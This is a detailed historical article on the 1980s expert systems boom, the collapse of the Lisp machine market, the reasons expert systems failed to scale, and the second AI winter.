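# The expert systems bust of the late 1980s and the second AI winter

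## Expert systems, the Stanford laboratory and the boom of the early 1980s

An expert system is a program that solves problems in a narrow field, such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers, by applying knowledge collected from human specialists. In the early 1980s expert systems were the most visible commercial product of artificial intelligence (AI). Start-ups sold them, computer makers built special machines to run them, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the largest funder of American AI research, made them central to the AI work in a billion-dollar programme. Between 1987 and the early 1990s the market for the special machines collapsed, the leading software companies lost money and shrank, and DARPA withdrew its backing. This was the second AI winter, the historians' term for a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after disappointed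 expectations. One laboratory at Stanford University was central to much of this history. Its researchers built the best-known early systems and then helped found two of the companies that sold the technology, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp.

### How an expert system works

The main parts of an expert system are a knowledge base, which holds facts and if-then rules, and an inference engine, which applies the rules to a case to reach conclusions. The builder writes down what a specialist knows and leaves the order of the steps to the engine, whereas in an ordinary program the programmer specifies both the steps and their order. At a reunion of the field's pioneers, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the computer scientist Peter Norvig said the attraction was that a builder could add more rules without restructuring the program.

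A rule from MYCIN, which Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics, shows how an expert system worked. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s, reproduces the rule. The rule has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, the stained culture showed no organisms, the infection may be bacterial, and the patient has serious burns. If all four hold, there is "suggestive evidence" that the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* is one of the possible causes.

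MYCIN reasoned backwards from possible conclusions. To decide whether *Pseudomonas* might be causing an infection, it looked up the rules that ended in that conclusion and tested their conditions one at a time. One such rule had four conditions: the patient had meningitis, the patient was badly burned, the stain showed no organisms, and the infection might be bacterial. The physician typed in the burns and the stain result. Whether the infection might be bacterial was more of a judgement, so MYCIN might have to work through other rules to settle it before returning to this one. If all four conditions held, MYCIN added *Pseudomonas* to its list of possible causes, and the recommended treatment had to take account of it. If the patient had no burns, the rule contributed nothing, whatever the other three answers were.

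The phrase "suggestive evidence" reflects how rarely a diagnosis is certain. MYCIN's rules therefore carried "certainty factors", which expressed how much weight a conclusion deserved, according to VOER's *Một số hệ chuyên gia*, a survey of expert systems on an educational website. Because the engine works rule by rule, a system can also record the rules it has used and show them to the user. Phillips reports that designers learned early on that people distrusted answers that came without reasons. The Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that an audience member came up to him after a talk and said he finally understood that an expert system was "a program that can explain itself".

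### From DENDRAL to EMYCIN

According to Roland and Shiman (2002) in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the DARPA programme of that name, Feigenbaum came to expert systems after meeting the geneticist and Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, who was working on how a NASA spacecraft might recognise life on Mars. Lederberg and his colleagues had an algorithm that listed every possible molecule for a given chemical formula. Feigenbaum proposed to search this enormous space with heuristics, the rules of thumb by which an experienced chemist discards most candidates without examining them. His team interviewed Lederberg and Carl Djerassi, the head of Stanford's mass spectrometry laboratory, and turned their reasoning into if-then rules. The resulting program, DENDRAL, worked out the chemical structure of an unknown compound from its mass spectrum. The team presented its results in Edinburgh in 1968,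 and many people regard DENDRAL as the first expert system.

Feigenbaum concluded from it that a program's success depends mainly on the amount and quality of its expert knowledge, and less on its method of reasoning. He called this "the knowledge principle". It was a break with his own training. His teacher Herbert Simon had built General Problem Solver with Allen Newell. That program was supposed to handle many kinds of problems with one general technique. Feigenbaum had grown dissatisfied with that approach and wanted to capture how a specialist solves a specific problem.

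MYCIN gave the principle its best support. Phillips writes that its accuracy in recommending antibiotics was comparable to a physician's, although VOER notes that physicians never used it routinely. But DENDRAL and MYCIN both worked in narrow fields, and their success did not show how much knowledge a program in a wider field would need, or who would write it down. Knowledge acquisition, the work of drawing knowledge out of specialists and putting it in a form the program can use, had already taken years for MYCIN alone.

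The principle also had a commercial application. If an expert system's performance depends mostly on its knowledge, an engine that can reason about infections should be able to reason about another subject once its knowledge is replaced. The Stanford researchers tried this by removing MYCIN's medical rules and keeping the rest, which they named EMYCIN. The industry called such a product a shell, meaning an expert system without its knowledge base, which buyers would fill with their own rules. A shell was meant to save each new project from writing an engine, a rule format and a way of questioning the user, but every project still had to do its own knowledge acquisition.

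The group behind these programs was called the Heuristic Programming Project. *The Stanford Heuristic Programming Project*, written by its staff, described a laboratory of about fifty people with two main goals, to understand scientific reasoning by modelling it and to construct "Expert Systems". The group was renamed the Knowledge Systems Laboratory (KSL) in 1984. A KSL brochure of about 1988 traced the laboratory back to the DENDRAL Project, which began in 1965, and then the Heuristic Programming Project, which ran from 1972 to 1984. It attributed the new name to "the diversity of the research now under way". Feigenbaum told the Computer History Museum that the group had found many useful applications in which it did not matter whether the program matched the best specialist in the field, so it was building "knowledge systems, not expert systems". The two reasons are compatible, though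 Feigenbaum gave his more than thirty years after the change.

By the time of the brochure, the laboratory had over 100 people in four groups, one of which kept the old name and had Feigenbaum as its scientific director. All of the laboratory's funding came from sponsored research and gifts. DARPA and the National Institutes of Health were its largest and longest-standing supporters.

### Two companies from one laboratory

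Rindfleisch, in *SUMEX AIM Resource*, a history of the computing facility that served Stanford's work on AI in medicine, lists both IntelliGenetics and Teknowledge among the companies that grew out of research there. (Cisco Systems is on the same list.)

IntelliGenetics grew out of MOLGEN, a Stanford project meant to help molecular biologists design experiments. Along the way, its researchers wrote some fairly simple programs for analysing DNA sequences, which biologists elsewhere wanted to use. Peter Friedland, who worked on MOLGEN, told the Computer History Museum that the group set up a free account on its own research computer, which attracted so many users that the head of the facility politely asked them to go elsewhere. In September 1980 Friedland, Feigenbaum and two biological collaborators, Laurence Kedes and Douglas Brutlag, founded the company to sell the programs. According to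 Feigenbaum, they asked a venture capital firm for $1 million, were told this was far too little, and received $2 million.

Biologists turned out to be a small market. In 1983 the company moved into shells, and at the end of that year it released the Knowledge Engineering Environment, or KEE, at about $60,000 a copy. KEE ran on Lisp machines, single-user computers designed to run programs in Lisp, the main language of AI research at the time. Roland and Shiman derive KEE from EMYCIN, as does Phillips. Friedland remembered that the company planned to base it on UNITS, a different Stanford package, but dropped the plan when engineers recruited from Texas Instruments designed a separate platform. Friedland's account deserves some weight because he was there, but on either account KEE came out of the same few years of work at Stanford.

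The company went public in December 1983. Phillips says it raised $9 million; Friedland said about $7 million. Earlier that year the Japanese firm CSK had bought a $1 million stake, along with the right to sell the software in Japan. Investors at this point were mostly buying biotechnology. Friedland noted that the 1983 prospectus was almost entirely about the biology, while the prospectus for a second share sale, which raised over $22 million in 1985, was almost entirely about expert systems. The company had renamed itself IntelliCorp in the summer of 1984, according to Phillips (Friedland said 1985, but Roland and Shiman's sequence of events also fits the earlier date). Revenue rose from a little over $2 million in 1984 to about $9 million in 1985. IntelliCorp, which Feigenbaum said "wanted to be expert systems," sold a majority of the biology business to the oil company Amoco in 1986.

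Businesses kept asking Feigenbaum for access to his systems or offering to market them. In 1981 he and nineteen colleagues instead founded their own company, Teknowledge, which was an AI company from the start. Roland and Shiman write that each founder put in a few thousand dollars. Nearly all of them came from Stanford, and they had expertise that few others could match but very little experience running a business.

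For a while they mainly sold their expertise. Denny Brown, who joined in January 1982, told the Computer History Museum that the early business was teaching, from a one-day briefing for executives to a six-month course that at its peak had 24 students from all over the world. The company then reworked EMYCIN into a shell called KS300 and later into S.1, which ran on larger machines. In 1984 it announced M.1, a shell for the personal computer at $12,000, a fifth of the price of KEE. The sales staff, several of them straight out of business school, had no time to develop a proper demonstration, so they showed corporate buyers "The Wine Advisor", a program that picked a wine to go with a menu. According to Phillips, the buyers were not impressed, but M.1 began to sell, partly because of its price and because it ran on an ordinary PC.

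Large corporations supplied much of the capital. General Motors bought 11% of Teknowledge in 1984 for $3 million and later raised its investment to $4.1 million. Procter & Gamble put in $4 million, the chemicals and machinery maker FMC $3.2 million, and the telephone company NYNEX $3 million. In March 1986 Teknowledge went public at $13 a share, 81 times its annualised operating earnings of 16 cents a share. That price made sense only if the company was about to grow very fast, which software companies do by selling the same product many times. But by Phillips's figures, half of Teknowledge's sales in the last six months of 1985 came from services and only a quarter from software.

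The whole field relied on expectations of this kind. Friedland remembered that nearly 10,000 people attended the 1985 international AI conference in Los Angeles, about 8,500 of them for the trade show. In 1986 forecasters predicted that the AI market would be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion in 1990. Phillips reports that actual revenues were around $400 million.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

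Government money arrived at the same time as the investors. From 1983 to 1993, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme spent an extra $1 billion on computer research aimed at machine intelligence. Roland and Shiman describe its plan as a pyramid in which better ways of making chips would lead to faster computers, which would run AI software for military applications such as a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system. DARPA meant to develop all the layers together and connect them. Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 of them per second, and the programme promised systems with 30,000 rules running at 12,000 per second.

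The programme was partly a response to Japan. In 1981, by Phillips's dating, the Japanese government, industry and universities began the Fifth Generation project, a joint effort to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck brought it to Americans' attention in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, which Phillips reads as an attempt to scare its readers into action. The book helped direct money into AI research, although the fear of Japanese supremacy proved unfounded. By then Feigenbaum had co-founded two companies that stood to gain from the alarm. Roland and Shiman also attribute the programme to the Reagan administration's arms build-up and to the belief among computer scientists that the technology was ready.

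### The warning of 1984

Some researchers were already nervous. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in Austin, Texas, a panel discussed whether the field was heading for a fall. The transcript, printed in the association's magazine the following year as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that the moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, set out the scenario for a fall. Some popular histories credit the warning to Roger Schank of Yale and Marvin Minsky of MIT, others to Schank and John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University. But Minsky was not on the panel, and John McDermott argued against the worry.

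He asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing collapsed because its autonomous vehicles failed to roll, the Fifth Generation came to nothing, every start-up failed and the big companies lost interest. In this scenario, nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase, modeled on "nuclear winter", was already in use. He thought the scenario was unlikely, even in a milder form.

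Schank was more pessimistic. He said large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had, in many cases, only read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to disappoint and the heads of those companies to complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the people at DARPA who understood the research. John McDermott, who had built XCON, the expert system that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, replied that customers who got something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, would become better informed and keep paying. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than his own, he named several but admitted that he did not know how much their owners used them or how much money they saved, which weakened his argument.

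B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University criticized the technical premise. He said that the field had weak theories of knowledge and weaker ones of how to use it, and that people looked at a few working systems and concluded that they just needed more of the same: "Let's run 30,000 rules." DARPA's plan had the same number. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA and was also on the panel, correctly expected a shake-out among the machine makers and the expert-system companies, but he also thought that the government would sustain its funding.

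Histories usually date the start of the second AI winter to 1987, three years after the panel, but their dates for its end range from 1993 to about 2000.

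## Why the market for Lisp machines collapsed

The second AI winter is dated from 1987 because the Lisp machine market collapsed that year. A company that bought IntelliCorp's KEE might have to spend about as much again on a machine to run it. By early 1993, all four main makers of Lisp machines had gone bankrupt or left the business.

### Why Lisp needed its own hardware

Lisp's flexibility made it slow on ordinary computers. In a language such as Fortran or C, the programmer declares in advance that a variable will hold, say, a whole number, so an addition can become a single machine instruction. A Lisp variable can hold a number, a piece of text or a list at different times while the program runs, so the program has to check what it is adding every time, which takes extra instructions on an ordinary computer. *The Lisp Machine* (Withington 1991), a defence of the machines by an engineer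 at Symbolics, the largest maker, gives an example of what the checks are for. In C, 2,147,483,647 plus itself comes out as −2, because the true answer does not fit in the space available. Lisp detects the overflow and returns 4,294,967,294.

Lisp programs also needed a lot of memory. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the company that Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues wrote for an MIT course, explains the limit on the PDP-10, a Digital Equipment computer on which AI researchers ran Lisp. Lisp stores everything as lists, and each link in a list contains two addresses, one for an element and one for the next link. The PDP-10 packed both addresses into a 36-bit word, so each had 18 bits, enough to number 2^18 (about 262,000) memory locations. A large expert system could need many times more. Lisp programs also create and discard lists constantly, so the system has to reclaim memory that is no longer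 in use, which is called garbage collection. The PDP-10 had no instruction to help with this, and most garbage collectors made the program pause noticeably.

Researchers also had to share these computers. At MIT's AI laboratory, fifteen people shared one with a 1 MHz processor and two megabytes of memory, according to *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* by Weinreb, who worked there before he helped found Symbolics.

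Tom Knight and Richard Greenblatt, at the same laboratory, had a prototype of a single-user Lisp computer by 1974. The design that came out of their work used four bits of each 32-bit word as a tag to record the type of data in the other 28. The hardware kept track of types as it ran, so checking them took almost no extra time. The designers also chose machine instructions that matched common Lisp operations, which made programs more compact. In Knight's comparison, a short program for calculating factorials took sixteen instructions and 576 bits on the PDP-10, and ten instructions and 160 bits on his machine.

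Symbolics later added instructions that only a garbage collector would use. Its chief executive, Russell Noftsker, told Graylin and colleagues that the machine ran faster with the collector than without it, and that a programmer was ten times as productive on a Symbolics as on the alternatives. Noftsker was not a neutral judge, and the advantage was mostly confined to Lisp. He conceded that a well-written database would run faster on a VAX, one of Digital Equipment's ordinary computers. Graylin and colleagues estimated that a Symbolics cost perhaps five times as much as a Digital machine.

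### Four makers and a $200 million market

By 1980 other laboratories wanted the machine too, and MIT had no intention of manufacturing computers. Greenblatt proposed a company with no outside investors and himself as chief executive. According to Weinreb, Greenblatt's colleagues doubted that he could run a company, so the group split. Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and Noftsker and most of the others, including Knight, founded Symbolics with venture capital.

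LMI built its machines by hand and had sold only 23 of them by the end of 1983, according to Phillips. It took outside money after all when Texas Instruments bought a quarter of the company that year. Texas Instruments soon tired of LMI's manufacturing problems, licensed the design and brought out its own machine, the Explorer, in 1984. Xerox sold Lisp machines based on work in its own laboratories. They were the cheapest on the market, and its two 1985 models cost $9,995 and $15,865.

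Phillips puts the 1986 market for Lisp machines at $200 million. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%, and a handful of others shared the rest. Graylin and colleagues give Symbolics's revenue for the peak year and the two that followed, and it is consistent with these figures.

| Symbolics's fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
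| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Product sales fell by 19% in the first year and by another 32% in the second. Revenue from services, mainly training and consulting, doubled over the same period but offset only part of the decline.

### From the first losses to bankruptcy

The trouble started before 1987. Symbolics lost $18.1 million after charges in the first quarter of fiscal 1987, which covered the summer of 1986. Tech Monitor, a trade news service, reported the loss and the layoff of 160 people, 17% of the company's workforce. It blamed the AI software companies, which were rewriting their products in C to run on ordinary computers. *Re* (Horton, 1988), a Usenet post that reprinted an article from the engineers' newspaper *The Institute*, gives the loss for the whole fiscal year as over $25 million. By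 the spring of 1988, Symbolics had reported six losing quarters in a row.

LMI failed first. It had not made a profit since 1980. Its sales in 1984 were $10 million, and by the end of 1985 investors had put $40 million into it. In the summer of 1986, the group that developed its process-control expert system left to start their own company. LMI filed for bankruptcy on 1 April 1987. Tech Monitor listed three bids for what was left. Gigamos, a Canadian firm, bid the most, $2.75 million, and got the company. Symbolics had offered $900,000. LMI had been losing customers to Symbolics since 1985, so its bankruptcy is weaker evidence of a shrinking market than Symbolics' losses are.

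Symbolics cut the price of its machine from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, according to Phillips, and in the spring of 1988 Tech Monitor reported a new entry model at $39,000. At that price, the company had to sell about three and a half machines to earn the revenue it had once earned from one. Tech Monitor also reported that Symbolics had about 730 employees around the start of 1988 and announced that it would cut another tenth of them.

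Symbolics' managers meanwhile disagreed about what to sell. Brian Sear, who joined as chief operating officer in December 1986, wanted to sell the software separately from the hardware and pursue a broad market, as the workstation maker Sun Microsystems did. Noftsker wanted to keep building high-end machines. Both men left their posts early in 1988. Graylin and colleagues write that the board forced them out, while Tech Monitor reported at the time that they had resigned and that Noftsker would stay as non-executive chairman. Two more chief executives followed. Withington wrote that by 1991 Symbolics was about a sixth of its former size. The company filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 1993, and a court dismissed the case in May 1996, according to Symbolics' *Form 8-K* (1996).

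The two big companies, Xerox and Texas Instruments, had left the market by then. Xerox moved its Lisp business into a new firm called Envos in 1988 and closed it a year later. According to Tech Monitor's *Texas Instruments 1987 net sales declined moderately*, Texas Instruments' AI business ran at a loss in 1987, partly because it had to set money aside after a major customer, presumably LMI, went bankrupt. Texas Instruments tried a cheaper machine in 1988 and dropped the Explorer line early in 1991.

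### Apple, IBM and Sun

Popular histories give a simpler explanation of the 1987 collapse. *This week in The History of AI*, for example, attributes it to computers from Apple and IBM becoming more powerful than Lisp machines. Other histories add that a half-billion-dollar industry disappeared in a single year.

The half-billion-dollar figure for the market seems too high. Symbolics, by far the largest maker, took in $114 million in its best year, which would have been only 23% of a $500 million market. It would have been 57% of Phillips's figure of $200 million, very close to the 58% share she reports. This agreement may be weak evidence, since whoever estimated the share could have started from Symbolics's published revenue. The market also did not vanish within a year. Symbolics still sold over $55 million of products in fiscal 1988, and Texas Instruments kept selling Explorers for two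 and a half years after that.

Desktop computers eventually outperformed Lisp machines, but they did not cause the market to collapse in 1987. In March 1988 Texas Instruments announced the microExplorer, an Apple Macintosh II with a board carrying Texas Instruments' own Lisp processor. Macintosh II owners could buy the upgrade for $10,000. Symbolics was preparing similar boards for the Macintosh and the IBM AT. If these desktop computers had already outperformed Lisp machines in 1987, there would have been little reason to pay $10,000 to put a Lisp processor in one.

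The Lisp machine's main competitor was the workstation, a powerful general-purpose single-user computer such as those sold by Sun and Apollo. Tech Monitor reported that when Symbolics introduced its single-chip Lisp processor, Ivory, in 1987, the company said it wanted to compete in markets that workstations dominated. New methods of implementing Lisp on conventional hardware had made it practical for workstations to run the language in software, without tags or special instructions. Weinreb describes the result as a little worse than Symbolics's own Lisp but "good enough for most purposes".

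Sun's workstations were also much cheaper. In 1988 their prices started at $14,000, while a machine in Symbolics's 3600 series cost between $36,000 and $125,000. Knight told Phillips that the Symbolics was still much the better machine for a programmer but cost about twice as much. Knight had helped found Symbolics and may have been biased, but the article that Horton reprinted also reports that the best Lisp machines outperformed workstations, which were far cheaper. Knight's factor of two seems low given the 1988 prices, although a Sun equipped for serious Lisp work may have cost more than the starting price.

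Symbolics had little chance of closing the gap. It designed its own processors and had to recover the cost from a small number of machines. In 1987 it claimed an installed base of 4,000 for the 3600 series, and a year later the industry analyst Harvey Newquist counted about 7,000 Lisp machines of all makes worldwide. Sun could buy processors from chip makers such as Motorola, which sold them to many other customers and improved them every year. Withington, who believed in the Lisp machine, admitted that its small market kept it a few generations behind in chip technology. The 3600 also came out about a year late and the Ivory machines about two years late, so they had to compete with newer workstations than the ones they were designed to beat.

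Workstations also had an advantage in software. Sun, Apollo and others used the Unix operating system, so a program written for one could be moved to another fairly easily, and a large stock of software built up. Symbolics wrote nearly all of its own software, from the operating system to the email program. A customer who bought a Sun for Lisp could also use it for other work.

### Saturation, leases and government money

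Phillips also blames saturation, writing that by 1987 everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one. Newquist even suggested that there might be more Lisp machines than experienced Lisp programmers. Weinreb calls that hyperbole, but his own account supports a milder version of it. Symbolics sold well to what he calls primary customers, the universities and corporate laboratories that wrote software on the machines. To keep growing, it needed secondary customers, who would buy a machine only to run a finished program. He says the company talked constantly about reaching them through other software and equipment firms but succeeded only once, with the computer-aided design company ICAD. Most secondary customers wanted to run their programs on computers they could also use for other work. Saturation and competition from workstations were therefore largely the same problem, because the laboratories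 would buy only a limited number of new machines and the next group of buyers preferred Suns.

Texas Instruments, which could afford to lose money on Lisp machines, made matters worse by cutting prices. It sold 400 of them to MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science at a price neither Symbolics nor LMI could match. The price cuts hurt its rivals' revenue, but they do not explain why Texas Instruments' own sales were slow by 1988.

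The role of government money is less clear. Graylin and colleagues argue that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme known as "Star Wars", funded many of Symbolics's customers, and that sales fell when this funding fell. Weinreb doubts that Star Wars bought many machines, but says the argument holds for DARPA, whose research grants ultimately funded many of the primary customers. He dates DARPA's cuts to the late 1980s and the general backlash against AI to around 1988. If his dates are right, both came too late to cause the losses of 1986, though they would have made a recovery much less likely.

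Symbolics's own decisions also hurt it badly. In 1986, expecting more growth, it signed ten-year leases on offices in Massachusetts and Los Angeles that it soon did not need and could not sublet. Phillips reports that the company later returned to profit for a while, and that the leases helped push it into bankruptcy. In 1987 it spent twice the industry average on research and development, including projects such as building its own monitors. That spending also helps explain the bankruptcy, but Knight thought Symbolics would probably have struggled even under better managers. Texas Instruments and Xerox, which had other businesses to support them and none of Symbolics's leases, gave up on Lisp machines before Symbolics did.

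## Why expert systems did not scale

The companies that sold expert systems shrank even though customers could now run the programs on cheap workstations instead of buying Lisp machines. The usual explanation is that expert systems did not scale. People have meant four different things by this: collecting the knowledge took too long, large sets of rules cost too much to keep up to date, the programs failed abruptly on cases their rules did not cover (brittleness), and success in one field did little to make the next field easier. The evidence for these complaints is uneven, and some of the largest systems worked well for years.

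### The cost of collecting knowledge

MYCIN, the Stanford program for choosing antibiotics, took twenty person-years to build and had only 475 rules, according to Roland and Shiman. That is about 24 rules per person-year. Strategic Computing was meant to produce systems with 30,000 rules, and at MYCIN's rate each would have taken about 1,260 person-years. A team of a hundred people would have needed over twelve years, longer than the programme lasted.

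MYCIN's rate is too pessimistic for later projects, because its builders also had to write the inference engine. American Express started from a shell called ART when it built the Authorizer's Assistant, which advised staff on whether to approve unusual credit card purchases. *Authorization Assistance* (Wiseman, 2003) quotes a Computerworld article according to which the first prototype had 520 rules and took almost six months. The team would have needed about 44 people for its rate per person to be as low as MYCIN's. With a team of five, each person would have produced about 200 rules a year, and at that rate 30,000 rules would have taken about 145 person-years. Even this may be optimistic for a large system, since builders usually start with the common cases and the rules for unusual ones are harder to find.

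The cost also depended on whether someone had already written the knowledge down. Kingston (1989), in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a system that advised British employers on dismissing staff. The consultancy Robson Rhodes built it with a shell in four person-months and had sold over 100 copies by mid-1988. Most of its knowledge came from employment law, which is available in print. Paul Harmon, who edited a newsletter on expert systems, told the Computer History Museum that procedures from a company's rulebook were very easy to capture compared with the rules of thumb that a builder had to draw out of a specialist in interviews. Several of the old shell companies later made a business of turning such rulebooks into software. But expert systems had attracted interest because they promised to capture the specialist's unwritten judgement. Feigenbaum recalled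 asking the head of Fujitsu Laboratories what he should tell Americans about Fujitsu's experience with expert systems, and being told, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge."

Shells did little to help with this. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator (2026) compares the expert systems boom with the current boom in large language models and argues that empty shells were not a viable business because most of the cost of an expert system was in acquiring and representing its knowledge. Feigenbaum had come to a similar view by 2018, when he said of the companies, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." His own knowledge principle already implied that a shell lacked the most valuable part of an expert system.

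Many customers also could not use what they had bought, which Phillips lists among the reasons the industry stumbled. Doug Lenat, an AI researcher who advised the company that made ART, remembered that customers usually began by turning off its advanced features because they did not understand them. The small part they still used was not enough to justify the product's cost. Lenat thought the companies should have built expert systems that helped people enter, debug and extend the rules of other expert systems before they tried to sell shells to industry.

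### Keeping XCON up to date

Digital Equipment tried and failed to write a conventional program to configure its VAX computers, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. It then invited John McDermott to build XCON, which by 1986 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy. Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year, while Roland and Shiman cite the company's own mid-1980s estimate of $40 million.

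Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder and harder to change. It had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them, some 3,100, changed every year. XCON had grown by fewer than 900 rules a year on average, so its maintainers probably spent much more time on old rules than on new ones.

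Maintainers had to update the rules as the computers changed. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a similar system at AT&T, explain in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993) that this was so expensive because maintainers could not choose when to make their changes. If the rules did not cover a new product when it came out, the sales staff could not use the system to order it. Digital Equipment's products were also too complex for one person to know all of them, so the company had to divide the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise.

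XCON had 6,200 rules, and adding another was no longer as simple as in the early systems. It worked forwards from the order, its rules gradually building a specification in the computer's memory. Whether one rule applied could depend on what other rules had already put there, so anyone changing a rule had to consider its effects on the rest. Digital Equipment developed a new rule language, RIME, to make changes easier and began rewriting XCON in it.

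AT&T tried a different design in its configurator, PROSE, which stored descriptions of the products and their constraints separately from the steps for putting an order together. For example, one type of shelf for telephone equipment had seven slots shared by two kinds of circuit pack, so the knowledge base limited the number of packs of the first kind to seven minus the number of the second. PROSE could use this one constraint to design a shelf or to check a customer's design, and it automatically flagged many contradictions between descriptions. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital Equipment's, and the design could only reduce the work each change required, not the number of changes. Wright and colleagues were describing their own system, but it was in use and could send the factory a valid order immediately, where the manual process had taken one to two weeks.

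The Authorizer's Assistant seems to have been easier to maintain than XCON. *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001) quotes the head of the company that developed it as saying that five people maintained the core system. Marilyn Stark, the American Express director in charge, said that it had been running since late 1988 and that the company had never had to rewrite the rules from scratch. Hernandez sold business-rules services and both people he quoted had reasons to praise the system, but thirteen years of continuous use is hard to explain if upkeep was ruinous. Kingston reports that credit policy also changed, several times during development alone, though probably not as fast as a computer maker's catalogue.

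A large expert system could be worth its high upkeep if it saved enough money. Digital Equipment could afford maintainers for a program that saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. A company with a smaller problem to solve would have found it harder to justify the same staff, which limited the market for large systems.

### Brittleness

In validation tests the Authorizer's Assistant handled 96.5% of transactions correctly, compared with an average of 85% for human authorizers, and it was usually much faster. But Kingston reports that it lacked common sense. It could not draw any conclusion from the name of the shop or restaurant where someone was using the card, and it could not make allowances for a cardholder who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby. A human authorizer would understand that without training. Such cases are rare enough that a program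 can fail on all of them and still be more accurate than people on average.

Roland and Shiman quote the historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that to true human experts these programs "amounted to little more than sophisticated reminding lists." That is too harsh on the American Express program, which outperformed the people whose work it did. Feigenbaum conceded that the first generation of products had proved narrow, brittle and isolated, and that description fits the program better.

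American Express could tolerate the brittleness for two reasons. The program only made recommendations, with the company policy behind each conclusion, to an employee who could question the cardholder by telephone. Its task was also narrow. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's reports that American Express had earlier abandoned another AI project that was too broad. Brittleness was a much more serious problem for Strategic Computing's applications. The Pilot's Associate was to combine five expert systems, covering mission planning, tactics and the state of the aircraft among other things, which had to work together in real time. A pilot in combat would presumably have had little time to notice that one of them had met a case its rules did not cover.

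Narrowness also limited the value of successful systems. Senator points out that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, so even a perfect diagnostic program would not save much of a doctor's time. This may be one reason physicians never used MYCIN routinely.

### Cyc

In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that the cure for brittleness was far more knowledge. A person in an unfamiliar situation can fall back on general knowledge or an analogy from a distant field, but an expert system has only its specialist rules. On this view, a credit program that also contained ordinary facts about babies, hospitals and winter might have made sense of the cardholder's explanation. The builders of expert systems had left such facts out because every specialist already knew them.

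According to this argument, existing systems were brittle, but rules and logic were not to blame. Its weakness is that collecting the knowledge would take far more work. A million rules at MYCIN's rate would take about 42,000 person-years. Common-sense facts are much simpler than MYCIN's medical rules, so the actual figure would be lower, but there are a great many of them and nobody had written most of them down.

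Lenat had begun the attempt in 1984 with the Cyc project at MCC, a research consortium in Texas, and later continued it at his own company, Cycorp. At the Computer History Museum's meeting in 2018, Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp described Lenat's strategy as staying small and living on dependable funding "long enough to figure out if you were right or wrong." Lenat agreed. Herb Schorr, who had worked on expert systems at IBM, saw the 35 years already spent on Cyc as a sign that the technology of the 1980s was premature.

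Senator describes Cyc as an attempt to build a store of common-sense knowledge for use in many fields, and as perhaps the most significant example of one lasting benefit of the boom, the systematic formalisation of knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued for a more ambitious achievement. Cyc's survival shows that people can keep collecting common-sense knowledge by hand for decades. But Cyc did not become the shared foundation that would have made other companies' expert systems less brittle, so it gives little support to the claim that enough knowledge would solve the problem.

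### The search for a general method

Strategic Computing's planners hoped to avoid starting again for every application by developing software so general that a programmer could take it off the shelf and load a knowledge base. Roland and Shiman call this goal the "generic expert system". Saul Amarel, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1985 to 1987, considered the phrase a contradiction, because an expert is by definition an expert in something. Roland and Shiman reply that people learn general skills, such as deductive logic, and apply them to whatever they study, so a machine might do the same.

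DARPA's target required fifteen times as many rules as existing systems had, running at 120 to 240 times the speed. Roland and Shiman trace the retreat from this target through two encyclopaedia articles by Frederick Hayes-Roth, the chief scientist of Teknowledge. In 1987 he gave the programme's aim as at least 10,000 rules, a third of the original number, and at least a hundredfold increase in speed, not much below the original target. In the 1992 edition he made no predictions about speed. He wrote that the field had no precise theory of which problems rule-based systems could solve, and no theory of how to organise knowledge so that a system could grow and people could still understand what it was doing.

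Faster computers could not supply either theory. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, argues that the hardware DARPA wanted eventually arrived, but that expert systems could do nothing useful on it. It says they "instantly hit a combinatorial wall", meaning that the possibilities a program must consider multiply as it grows. This seems overstated, because XCON was in daily use with three times as many rules as DARPA's typical existing system. By 2001, according to Stark, the Authorizer's Assistant had over 3,000 rules in its core and about 35,000 in all, more than DARPA's target. American Express reached that size by adding to one system in one field for thirteen years, but had not found a way to make the next company's system any easier to build.

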